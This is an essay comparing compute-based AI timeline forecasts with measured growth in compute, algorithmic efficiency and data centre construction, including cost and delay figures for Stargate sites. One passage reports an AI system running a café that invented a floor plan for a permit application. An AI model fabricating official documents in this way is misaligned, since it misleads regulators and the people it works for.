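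Astral Codex Ten compares forecast total growth of 3.6 times a year with measured total growth of 10.7 times a year. The forecast figure is easy to confuse with the measured growth of physical computation alone, which is also 3.6. It also doesn't fit the models well, since Davidson's settings multiply to about 2.5, and Cotra's growth starts at around 7 and drops to about 2.5 after 2025. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years at 2.5 times a year and 22 years at 3.6, so the miss was larger than it appears in the review.

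The measured total is uncertain too. Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The review's lower figure of 3.6 comes from a 2025 analysis that combined Epoch AI's data with projections for the next few years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, using 3.6 instead of 5 changes the time needed for twelve orders of magnitude of growth by only about a year and a half.

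Before 2025, spending grew a little more slowly than Cotra expected and chips became cheaper a little faster, so her two errors cancelled out. Prices fell unevenly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin reported that computation had become about 30% cheaper each year over the previous decade. But the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, had risen by half since December 2025 because demand was growing faster than supply. A developer renting the same chips therefore got less computation per dollar, which is a cost overrun in the ordinary sense.

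Neither forecast allowed for longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies larger clusters of chips as the main reason training compute has grown since 2018, with longer runs and faster chips also important. Runs cannot keep getting longer forever, since a model that takes years to train may be obsolete by the time it is finished. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs will reach their limit around 2031 (80% interval 2028 to 2039) if developers accept three-year runs, and sooner if they accept only shorter ones.

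It is too early to say whether Cotra was wrong to expect slower growth after 2025, since the slowdown may still come a few years late. The measured 3.5-fold annual growth in spending is a trend over several years, which can hide a recent change. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 in 2025 than it used for GPT-4.5. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will take up an ever larger share of the available chips, which cannot continue indefinitely.

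### Why the forecast of algorithmic progress was too low

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain per year. Cotra also knew of a study in which software for linear programming, a kind of optimisation problem, had halved its running time about every 13 months. Older work by Grace on six kinds of algorithm suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. A threefold yearly gain means halving every seven and a half months, faster than anything in Cotra's evidence.

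She then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured. For the anchors where she used a halving time of two years, this adjustment accounts for about a quarter of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, between her rate and a threefold gain. The rest comes from Hernandez and Brown's measured rate.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why AlexNet was a poor guide. The measured pace of progress can differ by about a factor of ten depending on which accuracy researchers choose as the target. If the target is easy, an old algorithm can reach it with a modest amount of extra computation, so a new algorithm saves little. If it is near the current record, the old algorithm might need an enormous amount of computation or never get there, and the new one appears to save almost everything. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019. Epoch AI instead used data on about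 a hundred image models and estimated that better algorithms double effective compute every nine months, though its 95% interval ran from 4 to 25 months and so included the older figure.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that progress at the frontier is faster because frontier tasks are hard. That is probably right, and transformative AI is a harder target than any existing benchmark. But Cotra had a reasonable argument for the opposite adjustment, that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear scores. Some people made better guesses, including Marius Hobbhahn, who later worked at Apollo Research. He predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data.

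### How well anyone can measure it

The usual figure of three comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, which compared language models from 2012 to 2023. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) lists three estimates that agree on roughly three to four, but one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts different tests of AI on a common scale, gives four to eight. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is now ten, though he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The highest range is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

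| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, images | About a hundred image models | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language models, calibrated on Meta's Llama models | 4 to 8 |
| Ho's personal best guess in 2026 | All training, including the stages after the main run | 10 (2 to 50) |
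| MIRI | The cheapest model to reach a known level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

MIRI's range should not go into a compute-based forecast because it measures how quickly the compute needed to repeat an earlier achievement falls. Developers can often repeat one with little compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. In one early case, the small model kept 97% of the large model's abilities and used 3% of the training compute. But developers have to train the large model first, so distillation does little to help them produce new abilities.

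Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also pointed out that comparing models from different years can bias estimates of algorithmic progress, because developers don't choose their computing budgets at random. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most computation, some of the benefit of their algorithms is attributed to computation, and the estimate is too low. If they use less computation than others, the estimate is too high. Ho accepts that his figure might be wrong by as much as a factor of nine for this reason. If progress were nine times slower than threefold a year, on a logarithmic scale, the gain would be 13% a year. That is slower than Cotra assumed, so in this extreme case her forecast of algorithmic progress was not too low.

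According to the 2024 study, language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the improvements directly by removing individual ones from small models and measuring how much more computation the models then needed. All the improvements together reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7, because the improvements overlapped.

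Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. It was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to the size of training runs in 2023 gives a factor of about 350 for this change, out of 3,360 for all the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. They estimate that the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data produced 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale.

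The measured growth factor for algorithms therefore depends on which older model is used as the baseline. If a researcher compares each year's largest model with an LSTM, the comparison shows algorithmic progress every year because the models get larger, even if nobody has invented anything since 2017. The same models might show no progress when compared with an early Transformer. Cotra's forecast multiplies growth in physical compute by algorithmic growth as if the two were independent, but if the gains depend on scale, algorithmic growth will slow when growth in physical compute does. That would make a ceiling on spending more serious than her model implies.

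However, the experiments used tiny models, and the estimate for modern ones extrapolates the results by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also hardly examined training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the progress. Companies have replaced raw web text with filtered and synthetic data chosen for the abilities they want. Better data reduces the computation a model needs, so it belongs in the forecast. But AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, which the forecast leaves out of its price for a training run.

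Cotra's model had no input for test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. In late 2024, OpenAI released models that reason at length before they respond. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the 2026 review, credits this change with much of the recent speed-up. It notes that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. Wiblin reported evidence from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, against the objection that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. On one set of software tasks, AI models still cost about 3% as much as people, even as the tasks became longer.

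### What the disagreement does to the date

The dispute over algorithms affects a compute-based forecast's estimates of both how much effective compute exists today and how fast it will grow. The following calculation starts with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 and multiplies it by the algorithmic gains of the five years since 2020. It then finds the year when effective compute reaches 10^35 FLOP, the requirement in the 2026 review's summary of Cotra's model. It ignores any limits on algorithms or spending.

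| Yearly gain from algorithms | Physical growth slows to 1.9 | Physical growth stays at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 (threefold, slowed by a factor of nine) | 2050 | 2038 |
| 1.4 (Cotra's assumption) | 2043 | 2036 |
| 3 | 2033 | 2031 |
| 10 | 2028 | 2027 |

A threefold algorithmic gain alone brings the forecast date forward ten years from 2043. Faster physical growth alone brings it forward seven years, and the two together twelve. Algorithmic progress was therefore the largest error, as Astral Codex Ten found, but the expected slowdown in physical growth also matters a great deal. Varying the rate of algorithmic progress within its plausible range still moves the date by more than a decade.

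By the same calculation, Grok 4's training run counts as about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms with a threefold gain, more than the 10^28 at the centre of Cotra's lifetime anchor. With a tenfold gain it counts as 5 × 10^31, which also exceeds the short-horizon anchor. Since nobody has built transformative AI, those requirements now look too low, and faster algorithmic progress strengthens that evidence.

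### Davidson's model with new numbers

In 2025 John Crox recalculated Davidson's model, assuming that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The new figure came from Epoch AI's measurements of annual growth in training compute (four- to fivefold) and algorithmic efficiency (threefold). The predicted date for full automation of the economy moved from about 2040 to about 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes this shift to the measured growth rates, but they explain only about half of it.

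| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Measured growth only | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, with growth slowing from 2025 | About 2030 |

The other change was Crox's assumption that the best systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. He estimated their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP and used Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more compute. This reduced the compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.

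The 2.5% was a judgement, and Crox called it the more debatable of the two changes. He considered anything from 1% to 10% possible. His most aggressive scenario, with 10% and no slowdown, had AI performing all tasks by the end of 2026, which has not happened. His most conservative scenario gave 2035. The move to late 2034 is therefore the fairest measure of the error in Davidson's growth inputs. It is an underrun of five or six years if the rest of the model is right.

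### Cotra's revisions

In 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, and Ho thought in 2026 that it was probably in the 2030s. Cotra has also underestimated AI's abilities over much shorter periods. In January 2026 she forecast how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year. METR, the research group where she now works, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

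The best model then managed tasks of about five hours. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. She gave only a 20% chance that the figure would exceed about 40 hours. In February, METR measured the new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called her forecast "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

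The 12-hour measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. But of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. METR's tests could not show whether the new guess was right either. By July, according to Wiblin, the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, and the most anyone could say was that they often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours.

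Cotra underestimated progress in her January forecast even though she allowed for faster progress than the long-run trend. In 2020, she had also assumed slower algorithmic progress than her main source had measured. Both errors were too pessimistic, whereas planners who underestimate the cost of railways are too optimistic. But the January forecast was about abilities, and long software tasks are only one part of what a transformative model would need to do. In the same post, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development in 2026, and considered it much more likely within three to five years.

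### Was the 2050 forecast an underrun?

Nobody can know whether the forecast dates were too early or too late until transformative AI arrives. There was an underrun in the inputs, because effective compute became available sooner than Cotra and Davidson expected. The belief that transformative AI will also arrive sooner than they expected rests on newer forecasts.

Cotra's standard is tenfold faster economic growth, or 20% to 30% a year, though Astral Codex Ten describes her result as a timeline for AGI. Most economists consider even 6% implausible this century. A system could do most office work and still fall short of her standard if factories, construction and regulation held back the rest of the economy. Some defenders of the original forecast make this argument. One still considers a median of about 2050 reasonable and puts their own at about 2045.

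This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the forecast as already refuted. But Cotra got to 2050 by estimating when the required computation would become affordable, and the growth rates in that estimate now look too low. Anyone who still forecasts 2050 needs a different reason, such as that the requirement is much higher than 10^35 FLOP, that something other than computation is the bottleneck, or that growth will soon slow.

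Even if the recent measurements are correct, slower growth alone could delay the date when developers can meet a requirement of 10^35 FLOP. Cotra assumed that algorithms could become at most 1,000 times as efficient for training on tasks of medium length. If efficiency tripled every year, they would have reached that limit in 2026. If algorithmic progress did stop there, and physical computation grew only as fast as Cotra expected after 2025, developers could meet the requirement in about 2045, or in about 2035 if physical computation kept growing 3.6-fold a year. The 2045 date requires the trends to end, and there is no sign that algorithms have stopped improving.

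The definition also limits how much we can infer from economic statistics. Cotra was forecasting a model that could transform the economy, and companies might take years to use it widely. Ordinary economic growth in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that such a model is far away, though the remaining weaknesses of AI systems suggest that it doesn't exist yet.

### Evidence and forecasts in late 2026

Measured abilities have improved faster since developers introduced reasoning models. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models that do not reason at length. The length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that.

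There are also signs of the feedback Davidson modelled, in which AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a study of people working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The share of working days on which they completed a very large piece of work rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026. The study measures programming output, which is only one part of research.

AI did much worse at tasks without clear instructions or quick feedback than at programming. In one experiment Wiblin described, an AI system ran a real café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin thought AI was improving at this kind of work, but found no good evidence on whether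 the gap with programming was closing.

Forecasters expected transformative AI well before 2050 but disagreed about how soon. According to Astral Codex Ten, most current estimates fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Wiblin shortened his timeline by about a year during the first half of 2026. He said he would be shocked by fully automated AI research in 2026, could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028, but he saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the American government, wrote in a personal capacity in March that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends".

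These forecasts refer to different events, and automated AI research might arrive years before economic growth of 20%. In a July report published by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of automated researchers could make slow progress if they could not divide up their work and combine the results. Wiblin also thought that a shortage of computation for experiments might limit them, so a company that replaced all its researchers with AI might only double its rate of progress.

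## What training and data centres cost compared with the estimates

Forecasters who use compute to predict AI progress price only the final training run, which produces the released model. AI companies use far more computation for research, including experiments, than for these final runs. The price also leaves out trial runs, unreleased models, salaries and the cost of serving users. It omits construction too, because forecasters price computation as if developers could rent it by the hour. Data centres are the part of AI most like the railways and power stations in Flyvbjerg's data, because they have budgets, permits and opening dates that anyone can check later.

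### What the price of a training run leaves out

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, and the final training run of GPT-4.5, which it released early in 2025, cost about $400 million. Epoch AI estimated the $7 billion figure from documents OpenAI had shown investors. These listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running models for users) and $1 billion for research computation, which OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed that the research spending was spread over two years, so it doubled that figure to $2 billion, bringing the total to $6.8 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

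For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the rental price. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip. The geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The run would have cost $130 million with every value at the low end and $1.2 billion with every value at the high end. The comparison therefore holds up, with one run taking about 6% of the year's bill. The gap exists because the $400 million estimate covers only that run, while the larger figure covers all of OpenAI's computation. It is not an overrun, since nobody had estimated that all of that computation would cost $400 million.

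The pattern also appears at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models the companies had released (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026).

| Company | Research computation | Share spent on final runs | Research bill per $1 of final runs |
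|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The companies spent the rest on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models they never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model whose training might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Final runs also account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, for example when a job fails.

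Leaving these costs out does not in itself make a forecast date too early, because forecasters measure both today's largest run and its growth using final runs alone. If the research bill is always ten times the price of the run, that factor cancels out. The ratio matters only when the total budget reaches a limit. Cotra allowed for this by assuming that a whole project would cost five times as much as its final run, but OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was about ten, even before salaries. If ten is right, a fixed budget buys a run half as large as Cotra assumed, which delays the forecast date by 3.5 to 6.5 months, depending on how fast effective compute grows.

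The share of computation used for final training runs can also change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research computation rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's. A forecaster who extrapolated from total spending would have expected a bigger run than OpenAI carried out. Conversely, a company that raised the share used for final runs from 10% to 50% could make its largest run five times as big without buying more chips.

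Serving users is a different kind of cost because users pay for it. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, which supported about $3.7 billion of revenue and so helped to fund research. However, inference also takes up chips that could be used for research.

Finally, the $400 million is the cost of renting the hardware for a four-month run. The run uses up a small part of the chips' working life, but someone must first buy the chips and build the data centre. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, cost nearly $10 billion. Forecasters who use rental prices assume that such clusters are built on time and at a price the rent can cover.

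### Three Stargate sites

Stargate is a $500 billion programme by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build AI data centres in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven sites with more than 9 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity, comparable to New York City's peak electricity demand. Three of the sites have both earlier and later figures.

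| Site and measure | First figure | Later figure | Change of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, Michigan: cost without chips | Over $7 billion | $16 billion | No sign of one |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico: start of operation | Late 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | New power supply |
| Abilene, Texas: buildings 3 and 4 finished | March 2026 | By April 2026, or after June | None for these buildings |

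OpenAI, Oracle and the developer, Related Digital, did not publish a budget when they announced the Saline site in October 2025, although it looks like the clearest overrun. Reuters reported only a multi-billion-dollar investment. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the project's value would exceed $7 billion, according to Planet Detroit (2025). By December, estimates ranged from $7 billion to $10 billion, according to Axios' *Data center project in Saline hits financing snag* (2025). In April 2026 Related Digital (2026) announced financing for a $16 billion campus, which is 129% above the lowest figure and 60% above the highest.

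The project itself hardly seems to have grown. OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) already described a campus of more than one gigawatt. *Saline Township*, the project page of the developer Related Digital, gives 250 acres and three buildings of 550,000 square feet, as does *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals* in the construction magazine ENR. The batteries Oracle is paying for were not a late addition either, since the local utility filed its contracts for the site in October 2025.

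More likely, $7 billion was never enough. The campus will draw about 1.38 GW, according to ENR. A data centre with power but no chips usually costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, so this one would cost $12 billion to $15 billion. Rising prices also contributed. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a 5.5% increase in the cost per watt of ordinary data centres and a 77% increase in the price of power transformers since 2019, but neither is nearly enough to double a budget in six months. The developer did not answer Tolomia's questions about the difference. Most of the apparent overrun probably arises because the first public figure was not a serious estimate, as with the Sydney Opera House.

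The developers of Oracle's New Mexico site, Project Jupiter, first planned to power it with gas turbines in two separate plants. Officially, each plant would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a much stricter permit. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, state regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*). In April 2026 Oracle announced that up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells would replace the turbines (Oracle, 2026).

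Using fuel cells instead of gas plants raised the cost of Oracle's New Mexico data centre by billions of dollars, according to Wallstreetcn's *Data Center Costs Soar! Is Oracle Facing Another Setback?* (2026). The blog Telecare Aware puts the cost of the fuel cells at $8 billion, a few billion more than the gas plants. Neither is a strong source, but Hess (2026), in *Oracle's New Mexico data center reportedly hits cost overruns*, also describes higher costs connected with the site's energy needs. The developers have spoken of investing up to $165 billion, so an extra $5 billion would be an overrun of only 3%.

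The delay is much more serious. The fuel cells still need gas from a pipeline. The Next Web (2026) reported that New Mexico's land commissioner refused in March and again in July to let the pipeline cross state land. Federal regulators opened a full review in May. The site was originally due to be operating in late 2026. In June Oracle told investors that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expected no power before 2029.

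In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, invoking a contract clause that covers events outside a company's control. Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) attributes the notice to the delay in securing power. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that Oracle wanted protection from paying rent if the site missed a planned 2028 launch, and that the company said it was not leaving the project. Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reports that builders were still at work in October while another permit proceeding was delayed.

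### Abilene and New Carlisle

Crusoe, the developer of Stargate's first site in Abilene, Texas, started putting up the first two buildings in September 2024 and had them running 12 months later. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects and data centres, had never measured a faster build, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe started buildings 3 and 4 in March 2025, and its building permits gave March 2026 as the completion date. Cleanview found that they were still not online in June, which would be a schedule overrun of at least 25%.

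Epoch AI disagrees, estimating in April 2026 that four of the eight buildings were operating, with a capacity of 0.6 GW. If so, buildings 3 and 4 were about on time. The difference may come from what each group counts as operating. In its work on build times, Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, unless satellite images show that power or cooling equipment is missing. Cleanview relied on a Crusoe press release, which is better evidence of whether customers could use the buildings, though companies also differ in what they call operational.

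Faults in power and cooling equipment also shut the site down for days at a time during its first winter. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand it from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, but that did not change the original eight buildings, so it does not explain why any of them were late.

Amazon started a data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time. The site uses grid power, whereas Crusoe and OpenAI chose to build gas plants at Abilene to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Amazon finished the first 500 MW in June 2025, and Cleanview's satellite analysis shows the site passing 1 GW in March 2026. New Carlisle then had five times Abilene's capacity by Cleanview's count, but somewhat under twice as much if Epoch AI's figure for Abilene is used.

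Either way, the grid-powered site reached a gigawatt first, but that doesn't prove grid power is generally faster. Amazon had built many large data centres and Crusoe had built none, and the grid connection available in Indiana might not have been available in Texas. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a connection grew from two years to as much as seven. A developer facing a seven-year wait could lose years to faulty turbines and still have power sooner than if it had waited for the grid.

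### The cost of a gigawatt

Crusoe's chief executive told Stanford students that the company's data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. The usual price is $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt for a building without chips or its own power station. Crusoe's figure is 75% to 113% higher, but it also covers power generation, which grid customers pay for through their electricity bills over many years. Showing an overrun would require an earlier budget for the same buildings and gas plants, which Cleanview does not report.

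Chips cost far more than either. Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said that the equipment inside the Saline buildings would add $30 billion to $40 billion to the $16 billion, according to Planet Detroit (2026). The total would be $46 billion to $56 billion, about two-thirds of it for equipment. OpenAI's figures for the whole programme are similar. It announced over $450 billion for more than 8 GW, or roughly $56 billion per gigawatt. This was part of a $500 billion commitment for 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Industry executives quoted by Reuters also gave a figure of about $50 billion per gigawatt.

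Companies measure the gigawatts in these figures differently. Some count only the power that reaches the computing equipment, and others include cooling and lighting. At the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, 1.4 GW of computing equipment needs about 2 GW in total. If Saline has 1 GW of computing equipment, its all-in cost is $46 billion to $56 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, but $33 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt of its total draw, which is 1.38 GW. Comparing a cost per gigawatt of computing equipment with an estimate per gigawatt of total draw could therefore create an apparent overrun of 40% from the difference in units alone.

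Chips make up most of the cost of a data centre, so a large percentage overrun on the building raises the cost of the computation it provides by a much smaller percentage. Suppose the equipment at Saline costs $35 billion and the cost of the buildings really did rise from $7 billion to $16 billion. The total then rises from $42 billion to $51 billion, or 21%. The table converts the overruns into delay using the formula from the first section. The row for gas plants compares $19.2 billion with $10 billion, within a total cost of $50 billion per gigawatt.

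| Extra cost | Increase | Delay at 10.7-fold growth a year | Delay at 3.6-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saline, buildings only | 129% | 4.2 months | 7.7 months |
| Saline, including equipment | 21% | 1.0 month | 1.8 months |
| Own gas plants instead of the grid | 18% | 0.9 months | 1.6 months |
| New Mexico, $5 billion for fuel cells | 3% | 5 days | 8 days |

The rows that include chips are the fairer measure, because a forecaster needs the price of computation rather than the price of a building. By this measure, paying for gas plants is worthwhile if they save more than a month or two. In New Mexico, however, the search for a workable power supply has already delayed the site by more than a year. The cost of the new supply adds only about a week to the forecast date, so almost all of the delay is missing from the budget.

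The conversion holds only while developers can keep increasing their budgets. Related Digital secured funding for Saline only after months of stop-and-start negotiations with investors.

### How many data centres are late

Two widely reported surveys in 2026 suggested that delays were common. In one, the satellite analysis company SynMax found that about 40% of American data centre projects due that year were at risk of finishing more than three months late. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, the company's analysts look for signs of progress such as cleared land and finished foundations, then compare these with permits, public statements and interviews. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, SoftBank's energy company, all replied that their sites were on schedule.

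Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, counted 140 data centre projects worldwide, totalling 16 GW, that were due in 2026. It estimated that 30% to 50% would slip to 2027 or later, compared with 26% of those due in 2025 (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that up to 11 GW of the 16 GW showed no sign of construction as of February, although a typical data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build. Still, Sightline knew of only nine cancellations and expected more capacity to come online in 2026 than the record of nearly 6 GW in 2025.

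Sightline counts a project as late if it opens after the year it was due, while SynMax goes by the length of the delay. So a project due in January 2026 that opens that December is on time for Sightline but eleven months late for SynMax, and one due in December that opens the next month is late only for Sightline. The two firms' percentages overlap, but the firms may not be counting the same projects as late. Both percentages were also predictions made early in the year, rather than counts made at its end.

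The developer's schedule is also easy to misread. According to Epoch AI, the developer promised only the first building of the Shackelford campus by late 2026, and the full campus is due at the end of 2028. Tom's Hardware presents the whole campus as due in the second half of 2026, and describes satellite images from April that show work on only one building. SynMax thought 2027 was more realistic for the first building, which would delay one of the ten buildings by a matter of months.

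Knuhtsen and colleagues object more generally that such surveys treat press releases as construction plans. One developer, Energy Abundance, announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. Another, Cloudburst, planned 1.2 GW in Texas with only the first 50 MW due in 2026, but some published estimates count all 1.2 GW as due that year. When projects like these fail to appear, little real capacity is lost, because their developers often had not arranged finance, ordered equipment or secured a grid connection.

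Knuhtsen and colleagues also dispute Sightline's count of the capacity under construction. In the US version of that count, as reported by Bloomberg, about 5 GW of the 12 GW due in 2026 was under construction. They say satellite images show more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1% for sites the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for buildings that developers rent out.

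The small revisions don't show that developers met their announced dates, because SemiAnalysis had already discounted the dates it considered unrealistic. They show only that its corrected dates changed little in six months. SemiAnalysis also sells its forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in their appearing reliable. As with Swedish roads and railways, the size of the overrun depends on the baseline. Announced dates are the right baseline for judging developers' promises, but corrected forecasts are better for predicting how much capacity will exist.

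Their examples show that serious projects run late too. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a site for the cloud company Nebius in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that it took 10 or 11, an overrun of at least 150%. By the end of 2025, only about 25 of the promised 100 megawatts had power. Even 10 or 11 months is very fast for such a building, so the overrun mostly reflects an extraordinarily short schedule. In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific moved its delivery date from mid-2025 to the end of the year, then missed that date too after trouble with permits, weather and a redesign of Nvidia's chips.

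Compute-based forecasts already reflect ordinary project delays, because Cotra and Epoch AI extrapolate from growth in the computation that developers have actually used, which past delays have slowed. Subtracting another 40% for late projects would count those delays twice. An adjustment makes sense only if delays are getting worse, as Sightline's rise from 26% to between 30% and 50% would indicate if the higher range proved correct.

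### Build times and lead times

Records of finished sites avoid the problem of unrealistic announcements. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from permits or the first visible clearing of land, then looks for the first sign of operation and for when the site reaches 1 GW.

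These times are incomplete. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data centre. Averages of completed sites also leave out stalled ones. Project Jupiter will not lengthen the average time to reach a gigawatt until it reaches one, so the figures may be too optimistic for a project that has just begun.

Still, the largest sites keep growing quickly. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The difference, a factor of about 1.4 a year, comes from chips that do more computation per watt. If construction delays were already the main limit on AI, growth in these records should have slowed.

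Longer lead times, measured from the decision to build until the result is ready for use, could still slow things down later. Epoch AI estimated in an earlier analysis how lead times grow with the size of the investment.

| Investment in computation | What the developer waits for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About six months |
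| $3 billion | A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | An upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in computation adds about a year to lead times. Investors are unlikely to risk a thousandfold increase at once, so Epoch AI expects them to build in steps and check the returns from each before paying for the next. OpenAI's computation was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2-fold a year, which would take it to $1 trillion around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it to reach that level around 2035.

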